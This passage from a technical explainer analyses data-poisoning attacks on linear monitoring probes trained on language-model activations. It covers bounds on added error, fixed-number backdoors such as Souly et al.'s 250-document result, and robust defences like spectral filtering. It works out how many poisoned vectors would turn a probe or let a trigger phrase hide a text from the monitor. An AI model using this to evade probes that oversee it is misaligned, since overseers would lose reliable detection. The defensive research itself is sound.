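Sep is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. SD is the spread of scores within a class. The class shares are p₊ and p₋, and the variances of the scores in each class are Var₊ and Var₋. Size is the range of scores the clean classifier can give the attacker's examples.

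Their theorem covers any loss of the form ℓ(−y(w·x + b)) where ℓ is convex and never decreases. If L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, then

error after the best attack ≤ L + ε ℓ(Size)

The proof compares the poisoned and clean classifiers on the poisoned data. The poisoned classifier minimises the total loss on that data, so its total loss cannot exceed the clean classifier's. If the clean decision boundary passes through the permitted range, the clean classifier's loss on any poisoned example is at most ℓ(Size). Sep and SD affect the bound through L, which is small when the classes are far apart (high Sep) and compact (low SD).

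For the hinge loss, the bound is L + ε(1 + Size). With 3% poison, it exceeds 1 once Size passes about 32, and it is then uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their quantities cannot predict the actual increase in error.

The theorem applies to logistic regression, after rescaling the loss so that every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. An L2 penalty adds a term for the size of the clean weights. The theorem does not apply to ridge regression, whose squared loss also penalises scores that are too high on the correct side, or to a difference-of-means probe, which does not minimise a loss of this form. A clean probe already scores the sideways vectors from the previous section correctly, so they hardly raise the bound, yet 53 of them turned the difference of means by 39 degrees.

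### Tests on seven datasets

Suya and colleagues ran four published attacks against linear support vector machines (SVMs), which minimise the hinge loss, and against logistic regression. In three of the datasets, the task is to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST. Adult contains census records, and Enron contains emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Dogfish is the dog-and-fish task from Koh and Liang's experiment on a frozen image network, so it is the closest to a probe. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary. The table shows the strongest attack's result at 3% poison. The two ratios are for the SVM.

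| Dataset | Error before attack (SVM) | Points added (SVM) | Points added (logistic) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
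| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

For Dogfish, Suya and colleagues also give a rounded figure of 9 points. Accuracy before the attack predicts robustness poorly. Filtered Enron has the lowest error before the attack but the largest increase, while Adult has the highest error and an increase of about 3 points. The two ratios predict robustness much better, although for Adult this holds only when they are computed on the test examples that the clean classifier gets right.

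Seven datasets can only show that these factors correlate with vulnerability. In a preliminary test on MNIST 1–7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed gradually changed the vulnerability, which is some evidence that the factors cause it. The low figures may also partly reflect weak attacks, since nobody knows the optimal attack on these datasets and the bound is too loose to rule out stronger ones.

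Shrinking the permitted set helped less than the change in Sep/Size would suggest. On Enron, Suya and colleagues discarded examples too far from their class mean, either in total distance or along the line between the two means. This raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for MNIST 4–9, but the attack still added 25.6 points of error, compared with 31.9 without the defence. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, so a small permitted set does not seem to make up for overlapping classes.

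In another test, which is close to probing, they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from image networks of varying quality, and limited each feature of a poisoned example to the range found in clean data. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between added error and each ratio was −0.98. The pattern held when the networks were trained without images of trucks or ships.

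Later work has covered further settings without overturning the earlier findings. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) studies attacks on a linear layer trained on top of a trusted, frozen network, and notes that earlier research had left this setting largely unexplored. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants one particular example misclassified. They prove that finding the smallest number of label changes needed is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, their program quickly computes upper and lower limits on this number for many public datasets. A developer could run a similar check on a few important texts, since an average over a test set would not show how robust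 the probe is on each one.

### What this implies for probes

Nobody has measured Suya and colleagues' ratios on the monitoring probes described earlier, so what follows is inference. Probes for concepts that a model represents clearly should be hard to poison, because the activations form two compact, distant groups, and probes for subtle concepts should be easier to poison. A probe for French text is probably similar to the digit classifiers, which are hard to poison, while a probe for an intention to deceive may be closer to the spam classifier, which is easier to poison.

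Published AUROC values can be roughly compared with the datasets in the table. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, AUROC equals Φ(Sep/(√2 SD)), so an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a Sep/SD of 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.2. Both are lower than the Sep/SD of every dataset except the two Enron versions. The conversion is crude. Enron's Sep/SD of 1.18 would imply an error rate of 28% if scores were normal, but the classifier's error rate was 2.9%, presumably because a few emails with extreme scores inflate the spread.

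The size of the permitted set depends on whether the attacker can edit stored activations or only write text. In the 4,096-dimensional example, an attacker who edits activations can place one on either side of its class mean along the probe direction, at the usual distance of 64. This gives a Size of about 130 and a Sep/Size of 0.03, between the values for Enron and Dogfish. Nearly all ordinary texts score within 3 standard deviations of their class mean, a range of about 10. If an attacker who writes text cannot leave that range, Sep/Size is 0.4, higher than for any dataset in the table. Strange texts may well score outside the range, so 0.4 is optimistic.

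All these results concern average error on ordinary data. Suya and colleagues expect their factors to also matter for attacks on a single input or a subgroup, but did not test this. A probe for a well-separated concept may therefore still be vulnerable to the targeted attacks described earlier.

### Fractions and fixed numbers

To move a class mean by a given amount, an attacker must poison a certain fraction of the class. The ten vectors that moved the mean of a class of 1,000 by 0.63 would move the mean of a class of 100,000 by only 0.0064. A difference-of-means probe therefore becomes harder to poison in direct proportion to the amount of clean data.

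Backdoors in language models do not follow this rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned already trained models, though further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers,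 Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 examples were enough to backdoor a fine-tuned safety classifier at all three training-set sizes they tested, from roughly 8,000 to 33,000 examples.

In both studies, training changed the language model itself. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour. That explanation cannot apply to a probe trained to convergence, because ridge and penalised logistic regression have a single best solution, which depends on the data and the penalty but not on the order or number of training steps.

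An attacker can still backdoor a linear classifier with a fixed number of poisoned examples if the clean data occupies only some of the available dimensions. The classifier's weights in the unused dimensions do not affect clean examples, so the attacker can set them by adding examples that extend into those dimensions. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that the number of examples that suffices depends on the dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. When the dimension is large enough, a random direction works, so the attacker need not know which dimensions are unused. If the clean data fills a solid region of the space, the attack is impossible within the paper's framework, which requires the learner to fit all the training data.

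One theoretical guarantee gives a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient for an attack, but it is of little use for judging a probe because that number is proportional to the dimension. With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, it is about 41,000 times an unspecified constant. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that a single example can be enough to give linear or logistic regression any weights the attacker likes, if the attacker knows the rest of the data and can choose the example's vector freely.

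Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, drop the second condition. They minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the hinge losses), where a larger C means a weaker penalty. If the single poisoned vector lies in a direction the clean data doesn't use, the attack succeeds whenever the vector is longer than 1/√C, however much clean data there is. In a random direction that the clean data uses, the length that provably suffices grows with the number of examples. For 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions it is about 8,400, compared with a typical activation length of 64. Much shorter vectors worked in their experiments. On three of the seven datasets, covering spam, small photographs and voice recordings, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. They did not study whether filters would catch the poisoned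 example.

Ridge regression shows how the two regimes connect. Suppose that clean activations vary along a direction u with variance σ², independently of the label and of all other directions. The attacker adds k copies of a vector of length r along u with label 1. Applying the earlier shift formula, with N clean examples and b left out, the new probe gives the poisoned vector a score of

kr² / (Nσ² + λ + kr²)

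This score reaches ½, half the label, when

k = (Nσ² + λ)/r²

If σ² is positive and N is large, λ hardly matters and the attacker needs about σ²/r² poisoned vectors per clean example, so k grows in proportion to N. If σ² is zero, k equals λ/r² and adding clean data offers no protection. With r = 64, σ² = 1 and λ = 1, the attacker needs about 5 vectors against 20,000 clean examples and 49 against 200,000. With σ² = 0.01, one vector is enough in both cases.

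The answer also depends on how the developer scales the penalty. Some software adds up the losses, so a fixed λ has less effect as the dataset grows. Other software averages them, which is equivalent to raising λ in proportion to N in the formula above, so the attacker must poison a fraction of the dataset rather than a fixed number of examples, even in an unused direction. With averaged losses, Peinemann and colleagues' minimum length of 1/√C becomes √(λN), where λ is the penalty on the averaged scale. For 2,000 examples, that length is 1 at the penalty of 0.0005 used earlier, but 100 at a penalty of 5, which is longer than a typical activation.

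Whether the fixed-number result carries over to probes therefore depends on how the probe is trained. It doesn't apply to a difference-of-means probe, but it does apply to a weakly penalised probe with fewer examples than dimensions, because 2,000 activations span at most 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions and leave the rest unused. With far more examples than dimensions, few directions are likely to be completely unused, but a rare phrase may move activations in a direction where ordinary texts hardly vary. The number of poisoned examples required then grows very slowly with N.

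An attacker who can only write text may also be unable to trigger a backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues trigger theirs by adding a multiple of the poisoned vector to the input. For the photographs, this addition was about four times as long as the longest clean example. Someone who writes a prompt cannot scale its activation like that, so a backdoor that works when the vector is added directly may be too weak to move a real text across the probe's threshold.

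### The lethal dose conjecture

The results so far describe particular ways of fitting a classifier. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) estimates how much poison would defeat every possible learner, including one designed to resist it. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can classify a given input correctly with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for a training set of N examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input with N/n insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if the attacker controls one example in n, a sample just large enough to learn from will typically contain poison.

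Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few special cases, including normally distributed classes with variance 1 in every direction. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from the input to the nearest and second-nearest class means. The attacker makes the training data look as if the second class's mean were d₂ − d₁ closer to the input. No learner can detect this, because another legitimate distribution would produce exactly the same data. With two classes, the attacker needs to poison about Δ/2 of the training set. Here Δ is the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event) between two such normal distributions whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart.

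In the 4,096-dimensional example, a typical positive activation is at distance 64 from its own class mean and about 64.12 from the other. This gives a Δ of 0.05 and a lethal dose of about 2.5%, or 50 of 2,000 examples, up to the constant. The dose is small because the attacker needs to change the probe's answer for only one text. Changing the answer for an input exactly at the positive mean would require poisoning nearly half the training set.

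The conjecture is compatible with the fixed numbers above, even though N/n grows with the dataset. The conjecture limits what the best possible defence could achieve, whereas Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training without a defence. The value of n also differs between inputs. Wang and colleagues prove another case, in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated and a learner can only memorise them. The lethal dose for an input is then roughly the number of clean examples of that input. A linear probe should do better because it generalises between texts. But if no clean example contains a certain phrase, more clean data of the same kind may add no protection against a backdoor that uses it.

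The conjecture is unproven in general and hard to apply. Nobody knows n for a typical monitoring task, and the constant factor could change an estimate of 50 examples to 10 or 500. The conjecture also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. Suya and colleagues warn that it may therefore overstate the threat from attackers who can only add data, such as users whose conversations end up in a probe's training set.

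## Estimating class means when some of the data is hostile

A developer can make a difference-of-means probe harder to poison by replacing each class mean with a robust estimate. A robust mean estimator takes a dataset in which a fraction ε of the points are arbitrary and returns a point close to the mean of the rest. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s and solved it early for one-dimensional data. For high-dimensional data, the known methods were either inaccurate or took exponential time until 2016, when two research groups found fast methods that are nearly as accurate as possible.

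### Contamination models and the breakdown point

Every guarantee for a robust estimator assumes a contamination model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In Huber's model, the examples of a class are independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker likes. This attacker adds poison without seeing the clean examples. The replacement model is the strong contamination described earlier, in which the attacker inspects all n examples before replacing up to εn of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, also describe a model of intermediate strength, whose attacker can both add and remove probability but must do so blindly. They prove their main results for the replacement model.

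An attacker who deletes clean examples does limited damage but leaves no planted examples to find. Deleting the lowest 1% of a normally distributed class along some direction moves the mean by 0.027 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for the ten added vectors in the running example. Anderson and Phillips (2025) simulated such deletions in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, and none of the robust estimators they tested did better than the ordinary mean.

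The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest ε it tolerates before an attacker can move its estimate arbitrarily far. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single sufficiently long vector can move it any distance. The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of one half, and no reasonable estimator can do better. An attacker who controls half the data can make it look like an even mixture of two equally plausible distributions, with no way to tell from the data which one is genuine.

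Even when the poisoned fraction is below the breakdown point, some error remains however much data the developer collects. As in the argument for the lethal dose, an attacker can make two different distributions produce identical data, in this case two normal distributions whose means differ by order ε. For a single coordinate, the median's error is close to the smallest achievable. Adding one poisoned value for every 100 clean ones moves the median by at most 0.0125 standard deviations.

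### Why simple defences fail in high dimensions

The running example shows how much worse the estimates get with many coordinates. The calculations below use the same ratio of ten poisoned vectors per 1,000 clean ones, but assume a class large enough that sampling error is negligible.

Discarding the points farthest from the centre works poorly here, because the poison lies at a distance of 64, which is typical of clean activations. Clean distances have a standard deviation of only 0.7, and any cutoff strict enough to remove the poison would also remove half the clean data. Discarding the farthest 1% of points removes only clean activations, and the estimated mean stays 0.63 from the true mean.

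The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Every data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is, so a single very long vector is harmless. Ten vectors in one spot are not. Suppose the estimate has moved a distance a towards them. The clean points surround it on all sides and their pulls largely cancel, leaving an average of about a/64 per point in the opposite direction. The forces balance when

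1,000 × a/64 = 10

which gives a = 0.64, slightly more than the shift of the ordinary mean.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker can use a vector that differs from the clean mean by 1 in every coordinate, which puts it √4,096 = 64 away from that mean. This moves each median by only 0.0125, but over 4,096 coordinates the errors combine to 0.0125 × 64 = 0.80, so the estimator does worse than the ordinary mean.

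All three errors grow in proportion to ε√d, and Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this happens even with unlimited data. The errors of both medians grow this way despite their breakdown point of one half, because a high breakdown point only guarantees that the error is finite.

The Tukey median is a point close to the middle of the data in every direction. Its error for normal data is of order ε, without the factor √d. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the known approximations get worse as the dimension grows.

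### Why poison that moves the mean raises a variance

The fast methods rely on a simple fact about poisoned points. If a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε away in that direction on average. Their average squared displacement is therefore at least (δ/ε)², and their contribution to the variance along that direction is at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

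when displacements are measured from the clean mean. Measured from the contaminated mean, as a developer would have to do, the contribution is smaller by a factor of 1 − ε. A small amount of poison can move the mean far only by creating a large variance, and a computer can search for directions of large variance quickly.

In the running example, ε is 10/1,010, and the ten vectors add

0.0099 × 0.9901 × 64² ≈ 40

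to the variance along their direction, where clean data has a variance of 1.

An attacker could avoid this by spreading the poison over many unrelated directions, but the displacements would then mostly cancel and the mean would barely move. A robust estimator therefore only has to deal with groups of points that push the mean in the same direction, rather than identify every poisoned point.

### The spectral filter

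Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this fact into an algorithm, the filter, in a paper that first appeared in 2016. The filter uses the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the direction in which the data varies most. The corresponding eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The steps are:

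1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and the variance along it.
3. If this variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its distance from the centre along v, and remove the points with extreme scores.
5. Return to step 1.

Anderson and Phillips describe a common version of the code that stops when the variance is at most 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), where τ is the developer's guess at an upper limit on ε. For τ = 1% this is 1.14. In the running example, the variance along the direction of the poison is 41 on the first pass. The ten poisoned vectors lie 63.4 from the contaminated mean along v, while nearly all clean points lie within 4. The filter removes the poisoned vectors, computes a variance of about 1 on the second pass, and returns the correct mean.

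The cutoff in step 4 is harder to choose when the poison lies closer to the clean data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) sets it by comparing the share of points beyond each distance with the share expected under a normal distribution. Fewer than one clean point in a million should lie more than 5 standard deviations out, so if one in 100 of all points does, nearly all of those must be poison. The filter finds a distance at which the excess is large and removes every point beyond it. This removes some clean points too, but Diakonikolas and Kane show that there is always a cutoff at which at least two thirds of the removed points are poisoned. Since the attacker supplied at most εn points, the filter can remove no more than εn/2 clean ones in total.

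This tail test fails when the developer knows only a limit on the clean variance, because the clean data may then contain rare extreme points. The developer can instead remove points at random, with probability proportional to a score such as the squared distance along v. As long as the poisoned points account for at least half the total score, each pass removes, on average, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the filter never removes more than a fraction 6ε of the clean data. A deterministic version reduces the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them, but it may need up to εn passes.

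When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the original filter directly, it often removed no outliers because its theoretical cutoffs were too cautious. They changed it to measure distances along v from the median, because the poison has already shifted the mean, and adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. They then tested it on artificial normal data with 10% contamination, 100 to 400 dimensions and up to 400,000 examples. The errors of the ordinary mean, distance-based pruning and the geometric median all grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as that of averaging only the clean points.

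### Stability, and why a small variance is enough

When the filter stops, some poisoned points may remain. The proof that they do little harm requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that no small group of clean points has much influence on its mean or variance. Diakonikolas and Kane define this for clean data with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. A set S is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every direction v of length 1 and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

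|average of v·(x − μ) over S′| ≤ δ

|average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

For a very large normal sample and ε = 1%, the first average is largest when S′ leaves out the lowest 1% of points along v, which shifts the mean by 0.027. The second average is farthest from 1 when S′ leaves out the 1% of points farthest from the mean, counting both sides together, which lowers the average square to 0.925. Both conditions hold with δ = 0.028. In general, δ for normal data is of order ε√log(1/ε).

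Now suppose an attacker replaces a fraction ε of a stable set, and let D be the vector from the mean of the remaining clean points to the mean of the poisoned ones. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)DDᵀ

where Σ_clean and Σ_poison are the covariance matrices of the two groups. Suppose also that the variance of the mixture is at most 1 + λ in every direction, and consider the direction of D. The poisoned group's own variance cannot be negative, so the proof can drop it. By stability, the clean points contribute at least about 1 − δ²/ε. This leaves

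ε‖D‖² ≲ λ + δ²/ε

up to constant factors, so ‖D‖ is at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. The mean of the mixture is the clean points' mean plus εD. Since the clean points' mean is within δ of μ, the total error is at most of order

δ + √(ελ)

The developer can check λ without knowing which points are poisoned, so Diakonikolas and Kane describe the result as a certificate for the mean. If the filter stops once λ is of order δ²/ε, the second term is also of order δ, and so is the whole error.

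The proof also shows why the developer needs an accurate estimate of the clean covariance. If clean activations varied less along D than the developer assumed, poisoned examples could add the missing variance without pushing the total above the threshold.

### Error and sample size

The value of δ and the sample size depend on the assumptions about the clean data. The table gives the results that Diakonikolas and Kane report, omitting constants and logarithmic factors from the sample sizes. The last two columns evaluate the formulas at ε = 1% and d = 4,096, and indicate only scale.

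| Assumption about the clean data | Order of error | Examples needed | Error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known covariance, tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.02 | 41 million |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.03 | 4 million |
| Unknown covariance, variance at most 1 in any direction | √ε | d/ε | 0.1 | 410,000 |

None of these errors depends on the dimension, but the number of examples needed to reach them does. The developer needs many examples because sampling error adds to the error from poisoning and must be at least as small. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, prove an error bound of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n) for data with light tails and the same variance in every direction. For 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the second term is about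 2, so sampling error far exceeds the error from 1% poison.

If the covariance matrix is known, the variance can differ between directions, because the developer can rescale the data to make it equal in all of them, which is called whitening. Estimating an unknown covariance robustly takes much more data. The guarantee of Diakonikolas and colleagues for normal data requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, which is 168 billion here.

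No algorithm, however slow, can improve the errors in the first and third rows by more than a constant factor. For the first row, this holds for light-tailed distributions in general, but if the data is exactly normal, the limit is of order ε, without the logarithm. A more elaborate filter reaches this limit when the attacker can only add points. In the replacement model, there is evidence that any algorithm that reaches it must be slow, though the proof covers only statistical query algorithms, which are a broad class.

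The running example shows how much the assumptions limit the shift an attacker can cause. An attacker who can add 1% poison, and who knows that the filter stops at a variance of 1.14, can put the vectors 3.9 from the clean mean, which is as far as they can go without being filtered out. This moves the mean by 0.04. If the attacker can also delete the clean points at the opposite end, the variance falls, so the vectors can go farther out and the shift grows to 0.07. A developer who knows only that no variance exceeds 1 has to use a higher threshold, and Diakonikolas and colleagues chose 9. The table below compares the shifts when the attacker can only add points, and shows how far a shift at right angles to the concept turns a probe whose class means are 4 apart.

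| Estimator | Shift from 1% added poison | Turn of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, poison at distance 64 | 0.63 | 9° |
| Geometric median | 0.64 | 9° |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.80 | 11° |
| Filter with threshold 9 | 0.28 | 4° |
| Filter with threshold 1.14 | 0.04 | 0.5° |

The filter rows assume poison that stays just below the threshold and makes the filter stop at once.

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) replaces the dimension d in these results with the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances over all directions divided by the largest one. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1, the effective rank is about 42. Far fewer examples are then needed to bring the sampling error below the error from poison. Part of this reduction isn't a real gain, because the bound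 on the error from poison is proportional to the largest standard deviation and is therefore ten times what it would be if every variance were 1.

Their algorithms weight each point and adjust the weights iteratively, using one top eigenvector per step. They work without information about how heavy the clean data's tails are. If the covariance is known, or the variance is equal in all directions, they reach the best possible error for whatever moments the data has. If the covariance is general and unknown, an additional error of order √ε times the largest standard deviation remains. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient method can avoid this term in general, even if the data is otherwise well behaved. Methods based on much heavier optimisation can avoid it, but they need stronger assumptions and a number of examples that grows as a higher power of d.

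### Contamination near one half

Most of these guarantees require ε to be small. The reweighting methods of Oliveira and colleagues, for example, require the trimmed share, which is slightly larger than ε, to be below one third. Above that level, an algorithm can settle on weights that look locally optimal but give a mean arbitrarily far from the true one. Such high contamination is possible in a small class: if a developer has only 50 clean positive examples, an attacker who plants 40 more controls 44% of the class.

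Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, give the first efficient algorithm whose error is optimal, up to a constant, all the way to one half. For clean data with variance at most σ² in every direction, the error due to poison is of order

σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε))

Earlier filters also worked for corrupted fractions ε up to one half, but the better of the two discussed had an error of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 45%, this formula gives 6.7σ, while the newer filter's formula gives 2.1σ. At ε = 1%, the two formulas give nearly the same value.

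Chen and colleagues' sum-of-squares method describes the clean dataset with a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, then solves a relaxed version of that system in time polynomial in the number of examples. For normal data with known covariance, the error grows only as √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) as the corrupted fraction ε approaches one half, but the running time and the number of examples required increase steeply.

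### Other estimators

Median of means splits the data into k blocks, averages each block and takes the coordinate-wise median of the k averages. Anderson and Phillips use ten blocks. The method protects against very long vectors if fewer than half of the blocks contain one, so ten blocks guarantee protection against only four such vectors. The ten vectors in the running example, if assigned to blocks at random, would typically affect six or seven blocks.

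Median of means did nearly as well as the best estimators in several simulations by Anderson and Phillips with 10% contamination. This is surprising, because if the blocks were random, each would contain about 10% poison and their averages would all shift in the same direction. The poisoned points were probably stored together and fell into one or two blocks. A developer can't rely on an attacker to group the points this way.

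The estimator in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022) centres the data on a preliminary estimate, removes the t points farthest from that centre, and averages the rest. Anderson and Phillips compute the preliminary estimate by applying median of means to half of the data, and set t to the suspected number of poisoned points. Lee and Valiant designed the method for clean data with occasional extreme values, and proved that in very high dimensions it needs almost the smallest possible number of examples. It chooses which points to remove by distance alone, so it cannot find poison at a typical distance from the centre. In the simulations where the clean data had a variance of 1 in every direction and the poison formed a tight cluster at distance √d, it did considerably worse than the filter.

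Dong and colleagues improve on the filter by examining many directions at once. An attacker can put poison in up to d perpendicular directions, which the ordinary filter may have to find one at a time. Their method, quantum entropy scoring, gives each point x the score

(x − μ̂)ᵀU(x − μ̂), U = exp(αΣ) / trace(exp(αΣ))

where μ̂ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the data. The matrix exponential gives every direction a weight that increases exponentially with its variance. With α = 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top eigenvector, which the filter uses. In their code, Dong and colleagues divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue and recommend α = 4.

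Suppose the attacker in the running example puts six vectors in one direction and four in a perpendicular one. None of the ten would stand out by distance alone. The variances along the two directions are about 25 and 17. The filter first tests the direction with the larger variance, where the other four vectors look like clean points, so it needs another pass to find them. With α = 4, the six vectors score about 45 times as high as a typical clean point and the four score about 13 times as high, so a single pass can remove all ten.

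The algorithm removes the points with the highest scores, recomputes the covariance, and repeats until no variance is too large. In the version with a proven guarantee, the number of passes grows only with powers of log d, and the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. Dong and colleagues recommend whitening the data first and estimate the necessary rescaling from a separate clean sample, for which a developer could use a trusted set.

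Anderson and Phillips compared running times and errors on artificial data with 500 examples, 500 dimensions and 10% contamination. With a threshold adjusted for small samples, the filter had an error of 1.07 and quantum entropy scoring 1.04, while the ordinary mean had an error of 2.47. Averaging only the 450 clean points would give an error of about 1.05, so both methods removed nearly all the damage. On a laptop, the filter took 0.2 seconds and quantum entropy scoring took 0.7. In these tests, the value of τ mattered little for the best methods as long as it was at least the true contamination. These results may not hold for the activations of real models, which are not normally distributed.

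### From two robust means to a probe

To build a robust probe, the developer runs one of these estimators on each class and uses the two results in place of the ordinary class means in the difference-of-means formulas.

If the two estimates are within e₊ and e₋ of the true class means, w is within e₊ + e₋ of the true difference μ₊ − μ₋, so the probe turns by at most arcsin((e₊ + e₋)/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖). With an error of 0.04 in each class and means 4 apart, this limit is about 1 degree. Without a defence, ten poisoned vectors in each class, pushing the two means in opposite sideways directions, would turn the probe by 18 degrees.

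The developer must filter each class separately. In the pooled data, the distance of 4 between the class means adds ¼ × 4² = 4 to the variance along the concept direction. A filter with a variance threshold of 1.14 would mistake the variance from the concept for an attack and start removing the examples that show the concept most clearly.

Filtering each class separately also undoes the earlier attack in which 53 vectors along the concept direction moved the boundary by 1.6. Those vectors add nearly 200 to the variance of the positive class, so they are easy to find. Label flips are harder to find. Ten flipped positives in the negative class raise its variance by only 0.16, barely enough to trigger the filter, but they also move its mean by only 0.04.

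The defence makes a backdoor much harder to install. Without it, ten vectors in the negative class gave w a component of −0.63 along a direction u, and a phrase that moved activations by 13 along u could then hide an average positive text. If the attacker has to stay below the threshold of 1.14, the size of the component falls to 0.04, and the phrase would have to move activations by about 210, over three times the typical distance from the class mean. The protection is weaker when clean texts hardly vary along u, as is likely for a rare phrase. The poison can then account for all of the permitted variance, which raises the size of the component to 0.11, and a movement of 75 is enough. Whitening would remove this advantage, but only if the developer has an accurate estimate of how little clean texts vary along u.

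## Training and certifying the classifier itself

Robust estimates of the class means protect only difference-of-means probes. Probes fitted by minimising a loss, such as ridge and logistic regression probes, require different defences. Some remove or down-weight suspicious examples. Others keep the poisoned examples and provide a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction would have been the same without them, as long as the attacker controlled no more than a stated number of examples.

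### Discarding suspicious examples

Data sanitisation is the simplest defence. Before training, the developer discards every example that lies too far from the centre of its class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class centres. An attacker who knows the rule can still search the region it permits for the most damaging points. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) cites attacks by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang that get past several common outlier detectors, and presents a new attack on ridge regression.

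Their attack uses the fact that the ridge solution is a matrix times the vector v = Xᵀy, so w is zero whenever v is zero. The attacker adds m copies of the vector v/m, all labelled −1. These contribute −v, which brings the total to zero, and the probe then gives every text the same score. Adding more copies makes each one shorter and less conspicuous. In the running example, v is 1,000 times the difference between the class means, so its length is 4,000, ignoring sampling error. The attacker then needs 63 vectors, each about as long as an ordinary activation, which has length 64.

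Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned this attack for a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training examples. Once the poison made up about 5% of the data, the attack worked against defences that discarded examples by distance, loss or gradient size. Most of these defences did worse than no defence because they removed mainly clean examples.

In trimmed-loss training, the developer sets the share of examples to leave out and looks for the weights that best fit the rest. In practice, the developer fits the probe, drops the examples with the highest loss, refits, and repeats until the selection stops changing. This works when the poison contradicts the concept and the probe fits it poorly. In the earlier example, a single long vector left a weakly penalised logistic probe no better than chance. That vector has a loss of about 0.2, while clean examples average about 0.003, so trimming removes it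 and the next fit recovers the concept.

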